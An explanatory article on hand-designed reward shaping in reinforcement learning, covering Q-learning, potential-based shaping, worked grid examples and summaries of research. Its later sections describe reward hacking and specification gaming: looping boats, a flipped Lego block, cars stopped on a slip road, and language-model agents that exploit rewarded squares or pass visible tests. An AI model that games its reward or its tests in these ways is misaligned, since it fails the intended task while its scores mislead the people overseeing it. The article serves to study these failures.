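# When hand-designed feedback functions help or hurt reinforcement learning in complex games

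## Feedback functions and how a learning agent uses them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error without being shown the right answers. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers have used the method to train players of backgammon, Go and video games, to control robots, and to adjust large language models after their initial training.

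A reinforcement learning agent needs to receive reward often enough to learn from it. In a strategy game, the only reward that matches what people want may be the result, a win or a loss, after a thousand moves. This is a sparse reward, whereas a dense reward arrives at many steps. When reward is sparse, designers often write a feedback function, which is code that gives the agent extra reward during play or recommends actions to it. Evidence is mixed on the common view that such code works in simple tasks and fails in complex games.

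### A small game

One example is a game on a board of five by five squares. A piece starts in the bottom left corner, and the exit is in the top right. On each turn the agent moves the piece one square up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge leaves the piece where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the game, and 0 for every other move.

The state is the information that determines what can happen next. In this game, it is just the square the piece stands on. There are 25 states and four actions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance ("right with probability 0.9, otherwise up").

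What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards, in which each further step reduces a reward's weight by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The shortest route takes eight moves, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A route two moves longer has a return of about 0.39. Without discounting, both routes would have a return of 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter one.

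A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. If the agent plays well afterwards, moving right from the start is worth 0.48, while moving left, into the edge, wastes one turn and is worth 0.43. An agent with correct Q-values needs no plan beyond taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Q-learning is a standard way to find these numbers. The agent keeps a table of Q-values, all zero at first, and corrects one entry after every move. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey, give the rule in its usual form:

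Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new state. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, judged by the result of the move, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects. The agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

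At first, every entry and every reward on the five-by-five board is zero, so every correction the rule makes is zero too. A piece that moves at random needs about 107 moves on average to get from one corner to the other. When it reaches the exit, with α = 0.5, an entry for the square it just left rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time the piece moves into that square, an entry for the square before it rises to 0.225. If the piece took the same shortest route in every game, the entry for the starting square would first change in the eighth game. The reward's effect spreads backwards slowly, and a feedback function is an attempt to speed up learning by giving the agent useful feedback sooner.

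Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table. The agent plays a game, calculates the return that followed each move, and makes the moves with high returns more probable. In games for two or more players, researchers often combine either method with self-play, in which the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Large games have far too many states for a table, so researchers use a neural network instead.

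### Three forms of feedback function

A designer who wants to help the agent find the exit can write down the same piece of knowledge, that the exit is up and to the right, in three ways. One is extra reward for a move that looks like progress:

```
def extra_reward(old, new):
    if distance(new) < distance(old): return 0.1
    return 0
```

The agent adds this number, the shaping reward F, to the game's own reward r before it applies the update, so the update uses r + F. On the first move to the right, the entry for the starting square rises to 0.05.

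The designer can instead score the squares themselves. A potential function assigns each state a number that stands for how promising it is:

```
def potential(square):
    if square == EXIT: return 0      # the game is over
    return (8 - distance(square)) / 10
```

In potential-based shaping, the agent receives the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The first step away from the start gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09, and the step straight back gives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Under the extra-reward code, the step back had no penalty. This difference matters because *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that, under certain conditions, potential-based shaping leaves the task's optimal policies unchanged.

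Action advice leaves the reward alone and names a move:

```
def advice(square):
    if square.column < 5: return RIGHT
    return UP
```

A simple way to use such a rule is to have the agent follow it on some of the moves it would otherwise choose at random. An agent that followed it on every move would reach the exit in eight moves in its first game, but would learn almost nothing about the rest of the board.

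Extra reward requires the designer to judge what has just happened, a potential requires evaluating positions, and advice requires knowing what to do. All three are trivial to write for an open board, but in chess a decent player can count material (the usual rough evaluation) long before being able to name the best move.

Researchers use the word "shaping" loosely. Najar and Chetouani apply it to any mechanism by which a learner takes in advice, and note that some authors also count evaluations of past actions as advice. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) uses "reward shaping" only when a designer adds a signal to the task's reward, and treats replacing that reward or acting on the policy as something else. The narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing the things that can go wrong.

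### What counts as help and what counts as harm

The task metric measures what the designer wants. On the small board, that is reaching the exit in few moves, and in a competitive game it is usually the share of games won. The training signal is the number used to update the agent. Under reward shaping, as Bahrpeyma puts it, the agent trains on R + F while researchers still judge it on R alone. A rising curve of R + F is therefore weak evidence that the agent is improving at the task, because it may only be getting better at collecting F.

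The agent's objective and the designer's goal can differ even without a feedback function. Suppose a designer wants wins and does not care how long they take. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an even chance of winning on the eighth move has an expected return of 0.24, and a certain win on the twentieth has a return of 0.14. The agent will prefer the even chance, although it wins half as often.

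Whether a feedback function helps or hurts is judged against the same agent trained without it. An experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps the rest fixed is called an ablation. The result depends on which of three things is measured. Early speed is the amount of play the agent needs to reach a given level. Final performance is the task metric at the end of training. The third measure, behaviour the designer did not want, is the hardest to quantify because the other two may not reflect it.

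A feedback function can improve one of these measures and worsen another. If the small board had a hidden passage from the square above the start to a square beside the exit, an agent rewarded for getting closer would soon walk the eight-move route and might settle there. An agent without that reward would wander for much longer, have more chances to find the passage, and might end up with a three-move route. The feedback function would then have helped early speed and hurt final performance. In a strategy game with a bonus for captured land, the agent might learn faster and win just as often, but drag out every won game to capture more. When such behaviour goes so far that the agent collects a high training reward while failing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking. A classic example is an agent that walks in circles to earn the same bonus repeatedly.

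In large games, training a strong player can cost so much that researchers run out of budget well before the agent stops improving. "Final" performance then means performance at that point, so a feedback function that only speeds up learning will also appear to raise the level the agent finally reaches. With ten times the budget, the advantage might disappear or reverse.

### Where the practice comes from

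The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and colleagues tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe they could reward, but none came. This was an early example of the sparse reward problem. So they began to reward anything remotely like a swipe, at first just looking at the ball, and then only responses closer and closer to a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball around the box. Skinner kept changing what earned the food as the bird improved, whereas the simplest feedback functions stay the same from the first game to the last.

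The mathematical work began earlier than is usually stated. According to the online notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus established a result similar to that of Ng and colleagues in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

In the 1990s researchers applied shaping to robots. In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to train robots towards a target behaviour fixed in advance, and reported that results from simulation transferred smoothly to real machines. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a later paper in the same line of work, calls the code that scores the robot's behaviour the Reinforcement Program. It argues that a single number rating behaviour is fairly easy to produce, whereas supervised learning needs an error value at every step. That is still the main reason people write feedback functions. But the number can easily rate the wrong thing, a risk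 the paper's argument leaves out. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal.

Advice-taking has a separate origin. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn by being told. According to Najar and Chetouani, the first working system of this type, from around 1980, was a card-playing agent whose human teachers wrote concepts, rules and heuristics as expressions in the programming language LISP. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) then combined the idea with Q-learning. An observer watches the agent and can write suggestions at any time in a simple programming language. A neural network incorporates these suggestions, and further reinforcement learning refines them. Maclin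 and Shavlik found that advice raised the expected reward at whatever stage of training it was given, provided the advice was good.

### What makes a game complex

A designer can check a feedback function by eye on the five-by-five board because the board is small, the distance to the exit is plain, and a mistake would show within minutes. The same kind of code might help there but do harm in a complex game, because complex games differ from the board in four ways, each of which affects the feedback as well as the agent.

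In long episodes, small, frequent rewards can add up to many times the value of winning. If a win on move 1,000 earns a reward of 1, a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 makes it practically worthless at the start of the game, so researchers use values close to 1. With γ = 0.999, the win is worth about 0.37 at the start, while a bonus of 0.01 on every move is worth about 6.3 in total.

In games with hidden information, the player sees only part of the state. If fog covers the board, for example, `distance(square)` can't be computed from what the player sees until the piece has found the exit. The designer must then either base the feedback on what the player can see, which may mislead the agent, or let the code use the full state during training, which rewards the agent for things it cannot know.

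When a game allows many actions, random exploration is very unlikely to work and advice takes a lot of work to write. A player who can move any of thirty pieces in any of four directions has 120 actions each turn, and a short list of rules will cover few of the situations that arise.

When opponents adapt, no position has a fixed value. If a second player guards the short route to the exit, moving closer to the exit may lose the game. In self-play, the opponent changes along with the agent, so a rule that was sound against a beginner in the first hour can mislead the agent by the tenth. If both sides train with the same feedback function, both may fail to exploit the mistakes it encourages.

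All four properties make good feedback harder to write. But the first three also make the true reward harder to find, so an agent in a complex game needs the help more than an agent on a small board does. It takes experiments to tell which effect is larger, but most studies of potential-based shaping have used grid worlds and low-dimensional systems, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on robot learning. Failures in large games are hard to interpret because they may come from the game, the size of a bonus, the particular code, or the underlying learning algorithm.

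## How extra reward speeds learning

Extra reward can bring an agent to its first success sooner, shorten the wait between an action and feedback on whether it was good, and keep the agent away from states that don't matter. The value of each effect depends on the task and is sometimes close to zero.

### Finding the first success

An agent whose Q-values are still zero moves at random until it first reaches the reward. How long this takes depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses with each wrong move.

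An agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, 20 steps from the exit, and moves forwards or backwards with equal probability. Most of its steps cancel out, so its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Reaching the exit therefore takes about 20², or 400, steps.

Suppose the agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, and any error sends it back to the start. If it chooses at random, an attempt succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. An attempt lasts about two moves on average, so the first success takes about 2.1 million moves on average (exactly 2²¹ − 2).

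With a progress signal, the agent in both tasks receives 0.1 for each correct move and −0.1 for each wrong one. Suppose it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, breaking ties at random. At each new position it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time. The penalty then pushes that action's Q-value below zero, so the agent picks the other action next time. In the corridor, a mistake adds two moves, one back and one forward again. In the sequence, it also adds the moves needed to return to the same position.

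| Task | Moves to first success, at random | With the progress signal |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 20 steps | about 400 | about 40 |
| Corridor, 40 steps | about 1,600 | about 80 |
| Sequence with resets, 20 actions | about 2.1 million | about 125 |
| Sequence with resets, 40 actions | about 2.2 trillion | about 450 |

The same signal makes the shorter corridor ten times faster and the shorter sequence nearly 17,000 times faster.

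Many tasks lie between these two. Whitehead (1991) proved that, for Q-learning on idealised tasks with a single goal, the expected time to the first success grows exponentially with the depth of the state space if random actions lead away from the goal more often than towards it. Even a slight bias has this effect. If the agent in the corridor stepped backwards 55% of the time, it would need about 2,800 steps to reach the exit, and about 168,000 if the exit were 40 squares away. Whitehead thought that many interesting tasks have this bias, such as building an engine, where a robot fitting parts together at random would mostly make useless moves or undo earlier ones.

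Whitehead then added a critic that marks the agent's actions as right or wrong. With the critic, search time grows at most in proportion to the number of states, even if the critic gives feedback only occasionally. If the agent can also undo a mistake immediately, search time depends on the length of the solution rather than the number of states.

Random search is a weak baseline, though. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that Q-learning becomes tractable if every action carries a small penalty, or if the table starts with different values. The penalty lowers the entry for each action the agent has tried, which steers it towards actions it hasn't. Neither change uses information about where the goal is. A designer who compares a progress signal only with an agent that starts from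 zeros and receives no penalty may therefore credit the signal with gains that a simpler change would also have produced.

### Assigning credit over fewer steps

An agent that has reached the exit once still has to learn the route. As on the five-by-five board, the reward's effect spreads back one square per game along the shortest route, so it would need 20 games to get back to the start of the corridor. A policy-gradient agent instead makes every action in a won game more likely, including the bad ones, and needs many games for these errors to average out.

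Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how delay and noise affect the amount of experience an agent needs. Suppose two options have average returns μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₁ the higher, and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. To pick the better one with 95% confidence, the agent must try each about n times:

n = [ 1.64 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂) ]²

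If one move leads to a win in 51% of games and another in 50%, it takes about 13,500 tries of each to tell from wins alone which is better. An extra reward straight after each move could average 0.1 higher for one than for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. If that reward favours the move that wins more often, six tries of each are enough to identify the better move from the extra reward alone.

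Laud and DeJong's central idea is the reward horizon, the number of decisions an agent must make before it has accurate feedback on the first of them. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state the optimal policy visits, the agent can identify the best first action from the rewards of the next H actions, with a small chance of error and a reasonable number of samples. The horizon may be as long as the game when the only reward comes at the end, but it is one when the agent gets an accurate signal after every move.

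They then designed an algorithm that takes H as input and finds the best action for one state at a time by trying every policy that is H steps long. Its learning time grows exponentially with H but only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states that good play visits, and it does not depend on the total number of states. In the 20-action sequence, a horizon of 20 means trying about a million policies. A reward after every fifth correct action would reduce this to four searches of 32 policies each.

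Laud and DeJong also tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping reward that had already worked well and varied only its delay, giving the average reward after every action, every five actions or every fifteen.

| Shaping reward paid | Episodes until the walker averaged 11 metres |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
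| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

The experiment isolates the effect of delay well because the designer's knowledge was the same in all three shaped versions. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern on a 100-by-100 grid. Learning time rose with the horizon, and shaping hardly helped at the longest horizon, 198 steps.

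More frequent reward shortens the horizon only if it separates good actions from bad ones. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) showed this in a grid game much like the sequence with resets. The agent has to follow an invisible path, and each step off the path sends it back, so it must remember what it has found. With a reward only at the goal, an agent using RetNet, a type of neural network with memory, succeeded in 16% of games. Adding a reward of 0.1 for each step of real progress raised this to 75%. Replacing the progress reward with a tiny reward for re-entering squares the agent already knew, designed to come just as often, lowered success to 7%. Success rates changed in the same directions for the four other networks with memory. An agent without memory gained nothing from the progress reward,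 since it couldn't retain the path.

Some games need little help with credit assignment because the results of random play are enough to identify good moves. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) mapped every state of 155 tasks from Atari games and other standard benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent could play optimally by always choosing the action with the best average result when all later actions are random. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, solved 80 of those 104 tasks within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51.

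The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively before random play can settle which action is best. On benchmark tasks, it predicted how reward shaping changes the amount of experience that standard algorithms need. In the 20-action sequence, a player who takes the correct first action and then acts at random has a one in 524,288 chance of success, compared with zero after a wrong first action. Noticing that difference takes hundreds of thousands of attempts, whereas the progress signal reveals it after one. The benchmark tasks were deterministic and lasted at most 200 steps, so they are weak evidence about long games against opponents who adapt.

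### Narrowing the states worth exploring

In the worst case, even a systematic explorer must visit every state at least once, and a large game has too many states for that. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied how much of this exploration a designer's knowledge can save. They began with UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action in each state and adds a bonus for rarely tried ones. The bonus shrinks as the count rises, so the agent keeps returning to a region until it is fairly sure nothing better is there.

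In their version the designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) for each state. The true value V*(s) is the return that the best policy would collect from that state. The guess may be wrong, but it must satisfy one condition, for some number β of at least 1:

V*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s) for every state s

No state may be worth more than β times the designer's guess, Ṽ(s). The algorithm scales its exploration bonus by Ṽ, so it explores unpromising states less, and it caps its own estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s).

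The cap lets the agent rule out whole regions. Suppose the best action at a junction is worth 0.8, and the guess for the state to the left is 0.4. With β = 1.5, the cap on that state's value is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so going left can't be the best choice. Once the agent has made enough visits to learn where the left turn leads, it stops taking that turn and can ignore every state reachable only through it. With β = 2.5, the cap is 1.0, so the agent has to explore the left side too.

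Gupta and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret, the total return that the agent loses while learning compared with playing optimally from the start. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term is:

H β Ṽmax √( S_remain × A × T )

Here H is the number of steps in a game, Ṽmax is the largest guess, A is the number of actions, T is the number of games, and S_remain is the number of states that can't be ruled out using the guess. The limit for ordinary UCBVI has the total number of states in place of S_remain and a second factor of H in place of βṼmax. A further term, which grows only with the logarithm of T, accounts for discovering which actions to drop.

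The method had lower regret than ordinary UCBVI in all three small mazes where it was tested, and the cap usually contributed more than the scaled bonus. The gain was large in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and can use the guess to rule out the half without the goal, and much smaller in a single corridor, where there is only one way to explore. Small errors in the guess made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially in the corridors, where few routes lead to the goal.

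The theorem applies to this modified UCBVI, which never adds the guess to the reward, so it doesn't show that the usual practice of adding a shaping reward to Q-learning or a policy-gradient method brings the same savings. The condition on the guess also matters, because if a designer overlooks a shortcut, such as the hidden passage on the five-by-five board, the true value of a state may exceed its cap, and the agent may then rule out the best route.

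### How often the agent already succeeds

An agent that already succeeds fairly often may not need extra reward. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model that receives a picture of a puzzle and generates a video of the solution, which a program checks against the rules. In Maze, the video must trace a path from start to goal. In FlowFree, it must join pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill the grid. The model had first learned from videos of correct solutions, and after that it was good at Maze but very poor at FlowFree.

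Zhu and colleagues compared a reward for complete success with one that also gave partial credit. In FlowFree, the model earned partial credit for keeping the dots in place, connecting cells of the same colour, completing paths and filling the grid.

| Puzzles solved (%) | Before reinforcement learning | Success-only reward, 1,000 steps | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
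| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |

The success-only reward worked as well as partial credit in mazes, where the 0.7-point gap between them is within the sampling error of a 1,000-puzzle test. In FlowFree it did not improve the score, which stayed between 2.3% and 2.6% throughout.

For each puzzle, the model generates 16 videos, and training favours those that score above the group's average. When only success is rewarded, a group of 16 failures all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 66%, nearly every group contains both successes and failures. At 2.4%, about two-thirds of the groups would contain no success if every puzzle were equally hard. The true share is probably higher, because successes tend to cluster on the easier puzzles. Partial credit scores near misses above hopeless attempts, so the model can learn from groups with no successes. The program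 scored only finished videos, so partial credit came no earlier than the success reward, and its advantage was not due to timing.

In competitive games, the initial success rate depends on the opponent. A beginner may never beat a strong fixed opponent, in which case a reward for winning is useless at first. In self-play, the agent plays a copy of itself, so one copy wins whenever the game isn't a draw, and even agents that move at random win half of those games. Early wins can therefore be easy to get even in a very complex game, but the agent still has to work out which of its many moves mattered.

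### Why toy tasks favour hand-written feedback

In most of these analyses and experiments, the feedback was based on a good solution that was already known. Whitehead's critic knows the best action in every state. Laud calculated the shaping rewards for the large grid from the true values of its squares, and Gupta and colleagues made their guesses by multiplying the true values by random factors. The results show what accurate feedback can do, but not how accurate a designer's feedback would be in an unsolved game.

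Laud proved that the ideal shaping reward is the gain in true value from one state to the next, which cuts the reward horizon to one. However, a designer who could calculate this reward would already know how to play. On the large grid, agents with this reward came within a few hundred steps of the optimum after two million moves. Without it, they needed about nineteen million moves to find a policy that reached the goal in under 5,000 steps.

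On a toy task, the designer nearly knows the best action in every square, and even a crude rule like "get closer to the exit" is almost always right. Accuracy matters most where mistakes do the most harm. If the signal in the 20-action sequence rewarded the wrong action at a single position, the agent would repeat that action and get no further. A signal with a 99% chance of being right at each position would have an 82% chance of being right at all 20, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of being right throughout a sequence of 1,000. In most games an agent can recover from an occasional bad move, so the signal doesn't have to be perfect. But in a complex strategy game, the designer can't draw the optimal path and count how often the signal departs from it.

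## How extra reward teaches the wrong behaviour

An agent trained with extra reward learns whatever behaviour raises its total reward, only part of which comes from the designer's goal. This can go wrong in four ways. The agent may find a loop of actions that earns reward indefinitely. A bonus may be worth more than achieving the goal. The extra reward may be right in common positions but wrong in the ones that decide the game. Or it may reward a mediocre strategy so well early in training that the agent settles for it.

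### A loop that pays for ever

Suppose the goal is five steps away and gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. The feedback function adds 0.1 for each step closer and has no penalty for stepping back, like the extra-reward code for the five-by-five board. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets a return of

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.49 + 0.96 = 1.45

An agent that steps forwards and back for ever earns 0.1 on every other move:

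0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

By its 33rd move, the pacing agent has collected more reward than the direct route gives. Reaching the goal ends the game, so the agent can earn no more bonuses after that. The best policy is to walk four of the five steps and then pace back and forth beside the goal, which gives a return of about 5.17.

A much smaller bonus would remove the problem. Reaching the goal gives a higher return than pacing only if the bonus is below about 0.02, or about 0.002 with γ = 0.999. Long games need a γ close to 1, which leaves the designer less room for error. A penalty of 0.1 for each step back also works, since it cuts the return from pacing to 0.05, and potential-based shaping includes a penalty of this kind.

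Randløv and Alstrøm made the same mistake with their bicycle. In the first experiments of *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest. Ng and colleagues later showed that bugs like this come from shaping rewards that are not potential-based. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also lists a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

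OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to collect points in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners instead of finishing the race. Players are meant to finish quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% above that of human players and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

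The agent's reward was the game's own score, with no bonus added by OpenAI. The game's makers had designed that score for people who already knew they were in a race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, argues that the agent would probably not have gone in circles without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places. It concludes that a designer has to examine the whole environment along with the reward function. The collection also includes agents that farmed regenerating shields in StarCraft II, easy monsters in NetHack and animated flowers in Pokémon Red.

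### A bonus that outweighs the goal

A bonus can mislead an agent even when the agent can't collect it endlessly. *Action Guidance* (2020), a paper on real-time strategy games, gives the example of a chess agent that receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and an extra 1 for every piece it captures. Captured pieces don't come back, so the bonuses are limited. But an agent that captures ten pieces and loses gets 9, which is more than the 4 it would get for capturing three and winning.

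With a bonus of 0.01 per capture, all fifteen possible captures add up to 0.15, so no loss can score better than a win. But the agent will still give up some chance of winning to capture more pieces. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so taking all fifteen pieces rather than none is worth as much as 7.5 percentage points of winning probability. The designer might accept this if the agent learns much faster, but the agent would win a slightly smaller share of games, and the training reward would not show the drop.

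### Right in common positions, wrong in decisive ones

Taking an undefended queen is nearly always good in chess, but not when the queen is bait and capturing it allows checkmate. A reward for material could therefore be right in the vast majority of positions and still cause an agent to lose to anyone who knows about the exception. Opponents who adapt make this worse, because they can steer the game towards positions where the reward is wrong.

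*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, a sensible measure as long as the block stays upright. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

Checking the signal on ordinary play may miss such errors, because training changes which situations occur. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey about language models, reports that high scores typically reflect real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where high scores no longer reflect quality. A hand-written function has no training data, but it can fail in a similar way in positions its author didn't consider.

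### Settling early for a mediocre strategy

In the cases so far, the unwanted behaviour earned more training reward than the intended behaviour. An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour when the intended behaviour would earn the most reward, if the feedback first draws it towards a worse one.

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied agents that had to reach a goal in a maze. The reward was 1 for ending at the goal and otherwise the negative of the remaining distance. Reaching the goal earns the highest reward, so the best policy is the intended one. But some routes require the agent to move away from the goal first, and each step away lowers its reward. In a two-dimensional maze, an agent trained with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO learned to enter a corridor at the top and never found the goal in five runs.

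Removing the distance reward hardly helped in this maze. Two methods designed for sparse rewards each found the goal in one run out of five, and a third never did. The distance reward had replaced one exploration problem with another. Trott and colleagues then ran attempts in pairs and rewarded each attempt for ending away from its partner's endpoint. With this change, the agent still used distance as a guide but found the goal in all five runs.

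Even a correct reward can teach the wrong behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models to cross a small island to a goal, with a penalty of 1 for each step. The smaller models mistook water for the goal, probably because entering either ends the game. A step penalty can speed up exploration, as Koenig and Simmons proved for Q-learning, but here it penalised drowning quickly less than wandering, so training reinforced the mistake.

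### What happened as agents became more capable

The best-known experiment on capability and faulty rewards is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They trained agents on the proxies and measured their performance on the true reward.

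Some proxies included the right considerations with the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with another that seemed to capture the same idea, or measured the right thing over too small an area. Pan and colleagues then increased the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

| Task and true aim | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger networks? |
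|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, sharply |
| Epidemic: low health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, sharply |
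| Riverraid: points and smooth flying | Too little weight on smooth flying | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin: low total cost of treatment | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

One of the sharp drops happened where cars join a motorway from a slip road. With average speed as the proxy, small networks learned to slow the traffic slightly and merge. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the people in the stopped car were stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a phase transition, and testing only the small networks would have given little warning of it.

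The experiments also varied capability in ways other than network size. Letting the cars choose their acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Giving the epidemic agent more test results slightly lowered the true reward too. In Riverraid, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, and longer training on it first raised the true reward and then reduced it.

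In most cases, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated across games, even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference, so the proxies' flaws were not obvious. The correlation was usually lower after training than near the start. Reward hacking was greatest in pairs with a negative correlation and did not occur in pairs with a very high one.

Riverraid, the only game of the four, gives the weakest support to the idea that a flawed reward does more harm when agents are more capable. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, which raised their scores because passing checkpoints earned points. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Pan and colleagues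 replaced the true reward with the proxy in their experiments. But a designer who adds a small bonus to a reward for winning still rewards the agent for winning, so these results may overstate the danger of ordinary shaping.

### Is complexity the cause?

A complex game has more positions where a hand-written signal can be wrong, and it needs a stronger learner, which will try more strategies. Each of these makes failure more likely. If one strategy in a million exploits the signal, an agent that tries 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries ten million almost certainly will. The first agent would also almost certainly find one if exploits were a thousand times more common. A single failure in a large game is therefore not enough to tell whether more flaws in the signal or more search caused it.

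Pan and colleagues kept the task and the faulty reward fixed, so their results isolate the effect of a stronger optimiser. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains this effect geometrically. Each policy is a point inside a region with flat sides, and each reward function is a direction. Training moves the policy in the direction of the faulty reward, or proxy. If that direction is close enough to the direction of the true reward, both rewards rise together. But when the policy reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side, and if the angle between the two directions is too large, this movement lowers the true reward. More optimisation makes the policy more likely to reach that stage, while a more accurate proxy makes the harmful change of direction less likely.

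This kind of failure can happen in simple games too. Çağatan and Zhao also used a miniature boat race, on a circuit of a few squares, with a reward for entering certain squares in the right direction. They trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and at every size the models ended up stepping on and off a single rewarded square. None of the models had shown this gap between training reward and true performance before reinforcement learning. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without being trained on the task.

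| Boat race, average per game | Training reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, after training | about 22 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the task | 24 | 48 |

The smaller models found the loop first, and it earned nearly as much training reward as the laps, so switching to laps would have added little. Finer credit assignment didn't help in the two other tasks where Çağatan and Zhao tried it, and a standard bonus for varied behaviour didn't change the boat race result.

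Recent evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do more reward hacking. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested language models that submit solutions to an automatic evaluator. It found visible reward hacking only above a certain model size, and its measure of hacking rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in coding agents asked to build programs ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones.

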